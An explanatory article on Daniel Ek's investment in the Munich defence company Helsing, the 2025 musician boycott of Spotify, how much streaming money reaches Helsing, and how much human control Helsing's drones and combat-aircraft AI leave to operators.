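# Helsing, Daniel Ek and the 2025 Spotify boycott over military AI

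## Helsing, Ek's investment and the musicians who left Spotify

Helsing is a defence company in Munich that makes military artificial intelligence (AI), strike drones and aircraft. Daniel Ek, the Swedish businessman who co-founded the music streaming service Spotify in 2006, chairs Helsing's board, and his investment firm, Prima Materia, has backed the company since the year it began. In June 2025 Prima Materia led a €600 million funding round for Helsing. Over the following months the American band Deerhoof, the Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, the British group Massive Attack and many less famous musicians took their recordings off Spotify in protest. They did not want their songs, or the money from them, connected with weapons. Ek said the investment was right for Europe, and Helsing says its technology is being used in only one war, for Ukraine's defence against Russia.

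Much of the dispute depends on a few facts about money and job titles, and journalists on both sides got several of them wrong.

### From software to drones

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in March 2021. Reil had studied biology and started a games company, NaturalMotion, which the American developer Zynga later bought. Scherf had been a special adviser at the German defence ministry, and Köhler's deep-learning company, Hellsicht, became part of Helsing. At first Helsing sold only software. Its executives said the software used the infrared, sonar and radio sensors on military vehicles to help soldiers detect enemy drones and troops, according to Billboard's *Daniel Ek, Defense Tech and Why Some Artists Have Joined a Call*.

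In September 2023, Helsing (2023) was still advertising a "software-only approach". Its contracts by then included electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet, together with the Swedish arms maker Saab, and the AI for a planned European combat aircraft programme. People from the company had also been working in Ukraine since 2022.

At the end of 2024, Helsing unveiled a loitering munition called the HX-2. It is a drone with a warhead that can wait over an area before destroying itself by flying into its target. Helsing announced 6,000 of them for Ukraine, on top of 4,000 of a cheaper predecessor, the HF-1. By the middle of 2025 it had also shown an underwater surveillance system and bought an aircraft manufacturer, Grob. Helsing was a maker of battlefield software when musicians objected to Ek's first investment in 2021, but by the time of the 2025 objections it was manufacturing strike drones.

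### What Ek put in

In a venture funding round, a young private company raises money from a group of investors, mostly by selling them new shares. One investor leads the negotiation of the terms. The share price implies a value for the whole company, which is the valuation reported in headlines.

Ek founded Prima Materia, which is legally separate from Spotify, with Shakil Khan, an early Spotify backer. In 2020, Ek promised to put €1 billion of his own money into European technology over ten years. Prima Materia later backed Helsing, the battery maker Northvolt and a low-carbon steel company. It supplied €100 million of the €102.5 million in Helsing's first large funding round in November 2021, according to YPOG (2021), the law firm that advised Helsing on the deal.

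The American investor General Catalyst led the next two rounds, €209 million in 2023 and €450 million in July 2024. Helsing (2024) did not list Prima Materia among the investors in the second. The news site Sifted compiled a list of shareholders from a late January 2025 filing in the German company register, and BeBeez reposted the list. Prima Materia was still the largest single shareholder, with 16.83 per cent, a figure it confirmed. Companies tied to the three founders held between 14 and 15 per cent each, so the founders together had roughly two and a half times Prima Materia's share.

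Helsing (2025) announced that Prima Materia led its €600 million funding round in June 2025. Existing shareholders Lightspeed Ventures, Accel, Plural, General Catalyst and Saab also took part, as did a new investor, BDT & MSD Partners. The announcement does not break the total down by investor.

Many journalists nevertheless credited Ek or his firm with all of it. Even Kabachynskyi, who defended Ek in *Why Massive Attack’s Case Against Spotify Doesn’t Hold Up*, wrote that he had invested €600 million. A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2025), attributed more than $700 million to Prima Materia. The headlines made this an easy mistake. The *Financial Times* and CNBC both ran headlines in which Ek "leads" an investment of the full amount, as listed in the OECD's *Helsing's AI-Powered Military Drones Deployed in Ukraine After Major Funding Round* (2025).

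The size of Prima Materia's own contribution is unknown. The closest thing to a figure comes from Reuters, where Demetz wrote in *Defence start-up Helsing secures €600m in new investment round* that the firm had "doubled its investment". Taken literally, that would mean about another €100 million, a sixth of the round. But Reuters may only have been paraphrasing Ek's phrase in Helsing's announcement, "doubling down", which doesn't specify an amount.

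How much of the €600 million came from Prima Materia, Ek's firm, has only a limited effect on how much of Helsing it owns. At a valuation of €12 billion, €600 million buys about 5 per cent of the company. Assuming Prima Materia's 17 per cent stake had not changed since January, it would have fallen to about 16 per cent if the firm bought almost none of the new shares, or risen to about 21 per cent if it bought them all. The range is narrower still because part of the money was not share capital, as Sraders (2025) noted from the *Financial Times* report in *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia*.

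Sources also report the €12 billion figure inconsistently. The *Financial Times* published it first, citing insiders, and Helsing declined to comment, according to dev.ua's *Spotify co-founder invested in Helsing*. Sraders confirmed it independently. Demetz cited the same newspaper but wrote "$12 billion", as did Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek leads $690m+ funding round for AI drone maker*. Someone almost certainly swapped the currency sign, since the Reuters story converts €600 million into $693 million, and at that rate €12 billion is nearly $14 billion.

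### When Ek became chairman

Helsing was quoting Ek as its "co-chairman" by September 2023, twenty-one months before the June 2025 funding round. In November 2021 YPOG had said that he would join Helsing's advisory board, so he became co-chairman at some point between those dates. Ross (2025), in *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek becomes chairman of AI military start-up*, presented the chairmanship as a result of the 2025 round, and other music journalists also reported it as news.

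Ek has been described as both chairman and co-chair of Helsing. The company's June 2025 announcement called him "Chairman". In July 2026, when Helsing raised another $1.8 billion, The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* reported that Ek was staying on as co-chair alongside Tom Enders, the former head of Airbus, who had joined the board in March 2022.

### The first protest, and Ek's answer to the next one

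Ek's €100 million investment in Helsing in 2021 set off a "boycott Spotify" campaign on social media, but few musicians acted on it, and those who did were hardly known outside the industry. Darren Sangita, a British producer of psychedelic music with 2,141 followers on SoundCloud, withdrew his catalogue from Spotify and told Billboard, "I'm a zed-list music celebrity." The German techno producer Skee Mask urged his 16,900 Twitter followers to stop paying Spotify. Sameer Gupta, a percussionist in Brooklyn, moved to Bandcamp, a site where listeners buy music from the artist, and complained that money "taken from artists and musicians" was going to Helsing, essentially the same complaint that returned in 2025.

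Ek expected the criticism to return. In the *Financial Times* interview that accompanied the June 2025 round, he said that "AI, mass and autonomy" were driving the new battlefield, and added, "I'm sure people will criticize it and that's OK." He was not concerned because he was "100 per cent convinced that this is the right thing for Europe", as quoted in The Fader's *Spotify’s Daniel Ek secures €600 million investment in A.I military drone company* (2025). Ek spoke before any of the 2025 departures and knew only of the objections from 2021, although people often present his remarks as a reply to the musicians' statements.

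### The departures of 2025

The record label Kalahari Oyster Cult left Spotify on 26 June, according to the dates in The Fader's *All the artists leaving Spotify* (2025). It did not want its music "contributing to or benefiting a platform led by someone backing tools of war". Deerhoof, which usually gets the credit for starting the boycott, left on 30 June and was the first well-known band to do so.

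Deerhoof wrote, "We don't want our music killing people." The band also called Spotify a "data-mining scam" and said it would do without being discovered there if that meant "letting oligarchs fill the globe with computerized weaponry". Its statement opened with a headline about Ek spending $700 million of a Spotify fortune to become Helsing's chairman, which contains both of the common errors. Correcting them doesn't answer the band's complaint, because Prima Materia had put €100 million into Helsing in 2021 and led the new round, and Ek chaired the company.

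The Australian folk singer Leah Senior followed on 1 July. On 24 July, the Californian experimental rock group Xiu Xiu announced that it was leaving what it called "garbage hole armageddon portal Spotify". EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott* quotes the band as saying, "Spotify uses music money to invest in AI war drones." The money came through Prima Materia, not Spotify. King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, who left a day later, wrote more accurately that Ek "invests millions in AI military drone technology" and asked their followers, "Can we put pressure on these Dr. Evil tech bros to do better?" Farrant's *We don’t want our music killing people* reported that a few of their releases stayed up because of existing licences.

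Hotline TNT, a New York rock band, left Spotify on 22 August. All the artists in Michigan Public's *Musicians keep leaving Spotify in protest of CEO's defense investments*, another NPR report, cited Ek's ties to Helsing, but by then several had other grievances too. Jamie Stewart of Xiu Xiu complained of bad sound quality, of music becoming disposable and of pay that was "a joke". Hotline TNT's singer, Will Anderson, wanted listeners to go back to owning records. For some of these musicians, the investment plainly prompted them to leave but was only part of the reason, so it is hard to treat the number of departures as a count of people opposed to military AI.

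Leaving cost some of them more than others. Stewart expected to lose a noticeable part of a small income and added, "It's not going to make any difference to Spotify." Anderson held a 24-hour livestream in September and sold more than 300 copies of the band's album on Bandcamp, earning more than the band usually makes from months of Spotify streams. A band that tours widely can more easily afford to leave. Jake Saunders of Joyful Noise, Deerhoof's label, called King Gizzard's Spotify royalties "likely a drop in the bucket" beside its concert income, but said newer acts were "essentially being held hostage by Spotify". Some musicians cannot choose to leave. Complete Music Update explains that a recording contract may give the artist no veto over where the music appears, which leaves the decision to the label.

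Musicians had boycotted Spotify before. Thom Yorke of Radiohead withdrew solo albums in 2013 over low royalties, and Taylor Swift withdrew her whole catalogue the next year in a dispute over free music. Neil Young and Joni Mitchell left in 2022 because Spotify was the exclusive home of Joe Rogan's podcast, which they accused of spreading misinformation about COVID-19. All four came back. Those disputes were about Spotify's own practices, which it could change. Young and Mitchell, for example, returned once other services carried the podcast too. The 2025 protest was over Ek's investment in Helsing, a separate company, so Spotify had no obvious concession to make.

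Massive Attack joined on 17 September and asked their label to take their music off Spotify worldwide. They wrote of a "moral and ethical burden" in which fans' money and musicians' work "ultimately funds lethal, dystopian technologies". In the same statement they backed a separate campaign to withhold music from Israel, which helped spread the mistaken belief that Israel was using Helsing's drones. Angel Deradoorian followed a week later. Musikariak Palestinarekin ("Musicians with Palestine"), a collective of more than 160 musicians and bands from the Basque Country, announced its own boycott in mid-November, citing Ek's military investments as well as pay and the treatment of artists.

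### Ek's position since January 2026

On 30 September 2025, between the Massive Attack and Basque announcements, Spotify said that Ek would step down as chief executive. He has been executive chairman since January 2026, while co-chief executives run the company day to day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Spotify founder Daniel Ek once said he was the ‘least powerful person’*, described the chairman's role as focused on large strategic moves and capital allocation.

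Spotify said the decision had nothing to do with the recent controversy, and Ek said the change "simply matches titles to how we already operate". The timing alone does not show that the boycott caused it, and the boycott had done no visible damage to the business. For the third quarter of 2025, Spotify reported over 700 million monthly users and 12 per cent more paying subscribers than a year before. The new title removed little of what the musicians had objected to, because Ek still helps to direct Spotify and still chairs Helsing.

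Musicians kept leaving Spotify through 2026, although the duo Sylvan Esso left and later returned. On 2 November the *Irish Examiner* published *Boycotts are always difficult* (Demolder, 2026), an interview with Paul Savage of the Irish act Whozyerman. Savage was removing an entire discography from Spotify as a new album, *Belly of the Beast*, came out.

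## Whether streaming music helps to fund Helsing

To be complicit is to be responsible for someone else's wrong by contributing to it or profiting from it. The musicians who left Spotify earn nothing from Helsing, so they could have been complicit in its weapons only by contributing. Their statements mix three claims. The funding claim is that money from streaming pays for weapons. The enrichment claim is that musicians should not enrich a man who spends his wealth on weapons, whether or not anyone can trace a particular euro. The pressure claim is that leaving will push Ek to change course.

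Deerhoof moved from objecting to funding Helsing to objecting to enriching Ek. Its line about music killing people implies that the music helps cause the killing. The next sentence, which Michigan Public also published, was "We don't want our success being tied to AI battle tech", and that objection requires only a connection to Ek.

Massive Attack gave the fullest statement of both claims when the group described a "moral and ethical burden" on fans, who supply the money, and on musicians, who supply the work. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

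1. Subscriptions, and the music that attracts them, make Spotify more valuable.
2. Spotify's value makes Ek rich.
3. Ek spends part of that wealth on Helsing.
4. Helsing's weapons are wrong to make.
5. Anyone who knows all this and goes on supplying money or music shares the responsibility.

Whether the weapons are wrong is a separate dispute. The steps about money can be checked against company accounts.

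### One subscription, followed to Helsing

Spotify's subscriptions brought in €4.487 billion in its latest quarter, July to September 2026, according to *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元* (杨, 2026). With about 303 million subscribers, that is about €4.90 per subscriber per month. The average is low because it includes family and student plans and countries where Spotify charges less.

About €3.21 of that €4.90 goes on the cost of revenue. Most of this is royalties to record labels, music publishers and other rights holders, who then pay musicians according to their contracts. The rest covers things like card fees and cloud computing. Spotify keeps about €1.69. If its running costs fall evenly on every euro of revenue, they take another 95 cents and leave 74 cents of profit before tax. Official accounts for the first quarter, in Spotify (2026), show a similar profit margin, with an operating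 profit of €715 million on revenue of €4,533 million.

Ek's part of those 74 cents, the monthly profit on an average subscription, is about four cents, because his own company holds 5.8 per cent of Spotify's shares (11,993,298 of 205,832,527). Spotify's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the American regulator for 2025, lists him with 13.9 per cent, but that includes 16.6 million shares that he can vote but that belong to the Chinese company Tencent.

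Even those four cents do not reach Ek as cash. Spotify has never paid a dividend and does not expect to. Ek has drawn no salary since July 2017 and no bonus since 2018, although the company spent $694,484 on his personal security in 2025. He gains from Spotify when its shares rise, and he can spend that gain only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

Ek's shares were worth about $7 billion at the closing price of $580.71 on the last day of 2025, or about $24 for each of the 290 million people then paying for Spotify. This average is crude, since part of Spotify's value comes from advertising, but it is a better measure of the link between subscribers and Ek's wealth than the four cents. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so a loyal subscriber adds more to Ek's wealth than to Spotify's earnings in any one month.

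Ek has turned some of this wealth into cash. A 2025 opinion article in Worldcrunch put his recent sales of Spotify shares at €800 million, more than the entire June 2025 round. MarketBeat lists a regulatory filing, apparently from January 2025, in which Ek proposed to sell shares, but the list gives no amount. When a founder sells shares on the stock market, the money comes from the buyers, who may never have paid for a subscription. However, Spotify says it may use its earnings to buy back its own shares, and a buyback supports the price at which Ek sells.

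From there the money would pass to Prima Materia and on to Helsing. No published record connects a particular share sale to a particular investment, and Ek may have other sources of cash. Prima Materia's only contribution with a firm figure is the €100 million it invested in 2021, which is about 33 cents for each of today's 306 million subscribers. Even if the firm had also supplied all of the June 2025 round, which it didn't, the two sums together would be a one-time amount of about €2.30 per subscriber.

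The claim that streaming music funds Helsing is false if it means that subscribers' money goes to the company, since nothing in Spotify's accounts shows this. Streaming does contribute indirectly, but the connection is weak. Without subscribers, Ek's shares would be worth little, and he could hardly have promised €1 billion of his own money to European technology. Massive Attack's word "ultimately" fits this indirect connection. Sylvan Esso, an electronic folk duo from North Carolina, wrongly described it as direct when they left, writing that Spotify "directly funds war machines" (quoted in Stereogum's *Sylvan Esso Return To Spotify*, 2026).

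### The reply that the companies are separate

Someone running an official Spotify for Artists account replied in the comments under Massive Attack's statement. "Spotify and Helsing are two totally separate companies," the employee wrote, according to EBU Spotlight, and offered to discuss royalty payouts instead.

This is accurate, and it means that Spotify does not invest its own money in drones. Ek's fellow shareholders, who own about 94 per cent of the company, do not have a stake in Helsing just because they own Spotify shares. Martin Lorentzon, Spotify's other founder, owns 9.3 per cent of the shares, a larger financial interest than Ek's.

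But the reply does not answer the enrichment claim, which is about Ek, who has a large stake in both companies. Legal separation keeps the companies' debts and decisions apart, but a shareholder can still sell shares in one and put the money into the other. Ek is also an active shareholder at Spotify, where he controls 28.8 per cent of the votes.

The better objection to the enrichment claim is that it would also implicate a baker who sells bread to an arms investor. The sale leaves the investor slightly better off, but few people would call the baker complicit. The musicians can answer that they supply most of what Spotify sells, and that Ek would have no fortune without musicians as a group, even though any one band's catalogue hardly affects it. Whether that makes each of them responsible depends on how one divides responsibility for something many people do together. If responsibility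 is proportional to the difference each person makes, a band the size of Deerhoof, which had nearly 50,000 monthly Spotify listeners, bears almost none. Having a small share is a weaker excuse if knowingly taking part is enough to make someone responsible, though it still seems relevant to how much a band should give up to stop.

Ek also already has $7 billion in shares, so he could keep investing in Helsing for years even if every musician left Spotify tomorrow, unless their leaving lowered the share price. The case for withdrawing music therefore rests largely on the hope that he will gain less from now on or change his mind.

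### What happens to the money when a band leaves

Spotify divides royalties by streamshare. The company said in a statement to NPR that an artist whose catalogue accounts for 1 per cent of total streams earns 1 per cent of total royalties. There is no fixed price per stream.

Suppose the monthly royalty pool is €100 million and a band has 0.01 per cent of the streams, which earns its rights holders €10,000. If the band leaves and its fans keep their subscriptions and play other music, subscription revenue does not change. The pool is still €100 million, and the band's €10,000 goes to the other rights holders. Spotify's own share does not change either.

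This is an inference from the payment rule, and no one seems to have measured it for the 2025 departures. It fails if people cancel, or never sign up, because the music they want is missing. At the averages above, each lost subscriber costs Spotify about €1.69 a month before running costs. It also fails for the free service if fans listen less, because Spotify then has fewer advertisements to sell. The contracts are also more complicated than the payment rule. Subscription royalties are generally the greater of a percentage of revenue and a set amount per user, and some labels' percentages depend on targets such as the number of subscribers or the rate at which they cancel. A few agreements for the free service set a minimum payment per stream, so a departure could save Spotify money under those agreements.

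The pressure therefore has to come from listeners, and the bands that left had few of them relative to Spotify's total. When they left, Xiu Xiu had about 140,000 monthly listeners on Spotify and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard had 1.5 million, according to Worldcrunch. Together with Deerhoof's listeners, and assuming no one listened to more than one of the three bands, that is about 0.24 per cent of the 713 million people using Spotify that autumn. Spotify would still have grown if all of them had deleted the app.

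Boycotts sometimes hurt large companies. EBU Spotlight compares the Spotify case with the 2023 American boycott of Bud Light, which by some estimates cost the brewer more than a billion dollars in sales. In that boycott, the customers themselves stopped buying, and they could pick another beer from the same shelf. Some Spotify customers also reported cancelling, but subscribers who leave lose playlists and recommendations built up over years.

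### A year of results

Music Week's *Spotify subscribers hit 281 million in Q3* and Music In Africa's *Spotify reports rise in subscribers and strong profitability in Q3 2025* give the figures for the third quarter of 2025. The figures for a year later come from 杨. *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* (Cobb, 2026) and *Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026) report the same number of subscribers.

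| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 713 million | 788 million | +11% |
| Paying subscribers | 281 million | 306 million | +9% |
| Subscription revenue | €3.83 billion | €4.49 billion | +17% |
| Total revenue | €4.27 billion | €4.97 billion | +16% |

A supporter of the boycott could point to two weak figures in Spotify's results. Subscriber growth slowed from 12 per cent in the year to autumn 2025 to 9 per cent in the following year, and net profit fell by 42 per cent to €518 million. Profit fell because net financial income dropped from €245 million in the same quarter of 2025 to €33 million, and because Spotify owed more tax. The slower subscriber growth could have many causes. Revenue per subscriber rose, for example, and some people may have disliked paying more.

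Helsing did not suffer either. On 13 July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced that it had raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, and that investors had wanted far more shares than were on offer. Sources disagree on whether Prima Materia took part. The Next Web wrote that it "returned". Helsing's announcement does not include Prima Materia among the ten participants it names, and mentions it only afterwards, in a sentence about existing investors. Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* does not name it either, and Lunden (2026), in *Helsing is now Europe’s biggest defence tech startup*, explicitly lists it among the earlier backers "not in this round". Most likely Prima Materia stayed out and The Next Web misread the sentence about existing investors. But Helsing's list begins with "including", so a small contribution is possible.

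Prima Materia's absence from this round is weak evidence that the boycott worked, because Lunden reports that Accel and Greenoaks also sat it out, and no musicians were boycotting them. Prima Materia also kept a stake in Helsing. If it held between 16 and 21 per cent after the June 2025 round and has neither bought nor sold since, that stake would now be worth roughly $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion, which would make the loss of a few bands' catalogues small by comparison.

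The July round also suggests that Ek's money matters less to Helsing than it did in 2021. Without Prima Materia's investment that year, Helsing might have grown more slowly, or not at all. By 2026 it was turning investors away. Even if the boycott had persuaded Ek to sell his whole stake, other people would have bought the shares, and Helsing would probably have made the same drones. Unless Ek invests again, someone who subscribes to Spotify today contributes less to Helsing's weapons than a subscriber did in 2021, and perhaps nothing.

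This growth doesn't rule out an effect from the boycott, because Spotify might have grown faster without it. Spotify's records of who cancelled would help to settle the question. If fans of the bands that left cancelled more often than fans of similar bands that stayed, the difference would be a fair estimate of the damage. It would also help to know the reasons people gave for cancelling, and to compare the Basque Country, where so many musicians joined the boycott, with neighbouring regions. Evidence of an effect on Ek would have to be a sale, a resignation, or a credible account from inside Prima Materia that the criticism influenced a decision. No such evidence has appeared, and the public information is consistent with an effect too small to see.

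### What leaving did to the musicians

The effect on the bands is easier to see, and it varied. Hotline TNT did well at first. It sold albums during the livestream, and Will Anderson told NPR that the band's record sales on tour had tripled since it left Spotify. But this is one band's account from the first weeks, when the departure was news and fans wanted to show support, and a livestream like that is hard to repeat every month.

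The duo Sylvan Esso kept its music off Spotify for a year. It released a new album, *Ow ∞*, on its own label in September 2026, and a week later put it on Spotify with the rest of its music. Amelia Meath, the singer, said in a video that the year away had "felt really, really good" but had also been incredibly hard. It had become "unsustainable", she said, to keep employing everyone who works for the band without Spotify. She said that her politics had not changed, that she still believed in the decision to leave and that she would rather people listened somewhere else, but "we just can't figure out how to keep it off right now."

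Young (2026), in *The Spotify Paradox*, points out that Sylvan Esso is a well-established band with a loyal following, so less secure musicians should expect a harder time. They would lose more than royalties, because Spotify also recommends songs to new listeners, places them on playlists, tells fans about concerts and shows musicians who is listening. In the week Sylvan Esso returned, Spotify announced that it had all 58 of Taylor Swift's official music videos. Swift could probably take her audience anywhere, but most musicians depend on Spotify, which is why a protest can cost a band its income with almost no financial effect on the company.

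### Leaving anyway

Some of the musicians never expected to influence Ek. Jamie Stewart of Xiu Xiu told NPR that leaving would make no difference to Spotify, and called it "a very, very small way of standing up to what tech companies have become". A person can refuse to take part in something without believing that the refusal will stop it. People do this when they turn down a job at a company they think is harmful, knowing that someone else will take it. The streamshare argument doesn't address this reason for leaving, because it is about results. But the refusal does have to rest on an accurate account of what the person was taking part in. Musicians on Spotify were helping to increase Ek's wealth, some of which he has spent on Helsing.

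Worldcrunch gives a more practical reason. If bands like Deerhoof can make a living from records, downloads, merchandise and concerts, bands of similar size can do the same, and alternative services gain music that people want. The folk-pop musician Caroline Rose tried something similar in early 2025, before the June round and for reasons unrelated to Ek. Rose sold an album only on Bandcamp and at concerts, and it became her most profitable record because it was the first she fully owned. But she told NPR that new listeners were less likely to find it, and that touring with a full band would be much harder to sustain on such sales. Sylvan Esso's return suggests that this may not work for a band with a payroll.

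Another objection is that the other platforms have tainted owners too. Seth Hubbard, who runs Xiu Xiu's label, Polyvinyl, told NPR that many of these companies look problematic "under the hood", and asked, "And then where do you draw the line?" The singer Kadhja Bonet negotiated an early exit from her label, then announced that her future releases would not appear on Spotify, Apple, Deezer, Amazon or YouTube.

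Few musicians can afford to do that, but the objection doesn't rule out leaving only one service, because a musician who does so need not think the others are clean. Ek's connection with weapons is unusually close, since he chairs Helsing, which makes them, and his own firm helped to start the company. A band that quits Spotify over this and stays on Apple or YouTube is inconsistent only if the people who profit there are as closely involved in making weapons, which has to be checked owner by owner.

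## How autonomous Helsing's weapons are

Deerhoof objected to "computerized weaponry", while Helsing says a person always makes the final decision to strike. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a weapon can use a lot of software and still leave the choice of target to a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once switched on, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). Their sensors trigger a strike when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) counts landmines as autonomous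 weapons, along with some loitering munitions.

A remotely flown drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot watches the video and steers until impact. A drone with terminal guidance is not autonomous either, because its software steers it over the last stretch to a target someone has already chosen. The ICRC explicitly excludes "locking on" to pre-defined targets. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to people but do not fire.

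### What each product does

| Product | What the software does | What a person decides | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-1 | Keeps the drone on a chosen target | Which target to hit | Helsing |
| HX-2 | Navigates, finds possible targets and flies the final attack | Whether to launch, and whether to attack what the drone has found | Helsing and Ukrainian soldiers |
| Altra | Plans missions for groups of drones | Which targets to attack | Helsing |
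| Clarity | Finds enemy positions and prepares data for a weapon | Whether to engage each one | Helsing |
| Centaur | Flies a fighter jet and chooses when to engage | When to switch it on | Helsing |

The HF-1 combines Helsing's software with an aircraft from the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy. At a press day at Helsing's headquarters in July 2025, Simon Brünjes, who handles the company's drone business in Ukraine, said that once the HF-1 locks on to a target, the drone stays on that target despite jamming (Ukrinform, *Combat AI from Europe*).

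The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, a third of which is payload, and can fly about 100 kilometres. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* lists three AI functions. The drone can navigate without GPS by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with a stored map. Terminal guidance keeps it on the target if the radio link fails. Automatic target recognition finds and classifies vehicles and other objects.

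UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* gives co-founder Niklas Köhler's account of how the HX-2 attacks. Another drone or a soldier first finds a target, such as a tank, and the HX-2 receives its coordinates and description. An operator orders the launch. The drone flies to the area, looks for the tank, and attacks once the operator has confirmed that it has found the right one. UAS Vision describes the operator as "on the loop", which usually means a supervisor who can step in to stop a machine. But if the drone needs confirmation before it attacks, the operator is "in the loop". Helsing's representatives used the phrase "in the loop" at a trade fair in early 2026, according to *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026).

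Altra allows one operator to control dozens of HX-2s as a swarm. Janes reported that Helsing's Gundbert Scherf described the aim as "less operators and more drones", and that a colleague spoke of missions running ten times faster. This leaves the operator less time to think about each approval, though it doesn't make the drones autonomous. If twenty drones found their targets within two minutes, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each.

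Helsing presented Clarity on 11 November 2026. The software runs hundreds of AI agents, programs that work on different parts of a task in parallel, on the customer's own servers (Stanciuc, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*, 2026). The agents search satellite images, drone video, written reports and other data for enemy equipment and positions. Helsing says an operator checks the evidence and must approve sending any target to a weapon (EconoTimes, *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*, 2026). That makes Clarity a decision-support system, although hartpunkt reasonably calls it targeting software in *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026). Helsing has not named any military customer, so nobody outside the company has described how carefully operators check the evidence in practice.

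Centaur comes closest to selecting and engaging targets without a person. In 2025 Helsing and Saab let it fly a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. The pilot in Centaur's cockpit switched it on and, according to Ukrinform, did not intervene while the software chose the manoeuvres and decided when to engage. The results are secret. Helsing also staged a simulated fight for journalists in Munich between two jets flown by Centaur and two flown by experienced pilots. After about ten minutes the pilots had fired all six of their missiles without hitting anything.

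In September 2026 Helsing reported that Centaur had beaten real pilots several more times in simulated combat, according to ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). The simulations were for the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet that Helsing plans to fly for the first time in 2027. Helsing (2026) calls it an "autonomous combat aircraft". By the ICRC's definition, the CA-1 would be an autonomous weapon if Centaur could choose a target and fire a live missile without anyone approving the shot, but not if the jet flew itself and someone on the ground had to approve each shot.

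### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming can block both the video a drone sends its operator and the commands the operator sends back. Software can take over the steering, and map-matching can replace GPS, but a person's judgement about whether the thing on the screen is a lawful target is much harder to replace. If the jamming covers only the last few hundred metres, terminal guidance is enough, because the operator has already approved the attack. If it covers the whole target area, the operator cannot approve an attack, and the drone must either give up or attack without approval. Engineers can make the radio link harder to jam, but where that fails, making a drone more resistant to jamming means leaving more decisions to its software.

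Helsing (2024) promised that the HX-2 had "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" and kept "full human control and oversight". Its advertising did not address the conflict between these promises. If a drone needs approval to attack, an enemy can stop it by jamming the request. Janes took the company's claim of immunity to mean that the drone could search for, identify and engage targets with its communications link broken.

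In July 2025, Brünjes told Ukrinform that if an HX-2 loses contact over Ukraine, it returns to the last point of contact, where the operator can choose a new target or change the mission. Asked whether it could instead find and strike a target on its own, he said, "Technically, yes," but Helsing was not providing that capability to Ukrainian forces "at this time". He said this was because the fighting was on Ukrainian territory and the company wanted to keep the system under human control. According to Janes, he also said Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, in order to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens.

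An attack that the operator has already approved does continue without the link. Suppose it goes like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone finds a military truck 40 kilometres away, and the operator launches an HX-2. At its cruising speed of 80 to 90 km/h, the flight takes nearly half an hour.
2. The HX-2 finds the truck. The operator looks at the video and approves the attack from one kilometre away.
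3. Jamming cuts the link.
4. The drone dives at up to 220 km/h, or about 60 metres per second, and reaches the truck at least 16 seconds after the approval.

If the truck drives on during those seconds, the software follows it. The operator still chose the truck, so the drone is using terminal guidance and is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. But the operator approved an attack on a truck in a particular place, and the truck may now be passing a bus full of people. Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Without the link, the operator cannot see the bus or call off the drone.

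The same is true of an artillery crew whose shell is already in the air, and the law requires only what is practicable. However, a drone's software could abandon an attack when the link fails, whereas nobody can build a shell that turns back. Drones would then miss many legitimate targets that terminal guidance is meant to help them hit. A commander could still reasonably insist on this feature near a village, or not use the drone there.

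If human control means being able to understand, approve and stop a use of force, the operator in this example loses the ability to stop it for about 15 seconds. That loss seems modest and comparable to the loss with other weapons, but it grows with the time since the approval. Helsing says the HX-2 can lose sight of a target and recognise it again from its appearance, position and direction of travel, with 99.9 per cent accuracy. On a road with several similar trucks, the software would have to pick one, which is close to selecting a target. Köhler has also suggested that future versions could respond to a smokescreen by waiting for it to clear and attacking again. If the link was still down, the second attack would rely on an approval given several minutes earlier.

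According to Meta-Defense (2025), the HX-2 searches for, re-identifies and strikes its target after the link fails, while an operator remains "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. Both can be true only if the operator made the critical decisions before the link failed.

### The trials and the front line

The drones that Ukrainian soldiers first tested may have had none of these capabilities. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal presentation from the defence ministry of Germany, which pays for the drones it sends to Ukraine. The presentation covered trials by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Kyiv Post wrote that, according to the presentation, only 25 per cent of the HX-2s managed to launch. Both the HX-2 and the HF-1 were supposed to have terminal guidance, midcourse guidance (navigation on the way to the target) and visual target acquisition (finding the target by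 camera), but lacked the necessary components.

Other summaries of the Bloomberg report are milder about the missing software. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* says "not all" of the functions were installed, and European Pravda's *Media* (2026), which dates the presentation to 20 November 2025, says some components were missing. Bloomberg's sources also blamed faulty launch catapults, and jamming that cut the link between the drones and their operators.

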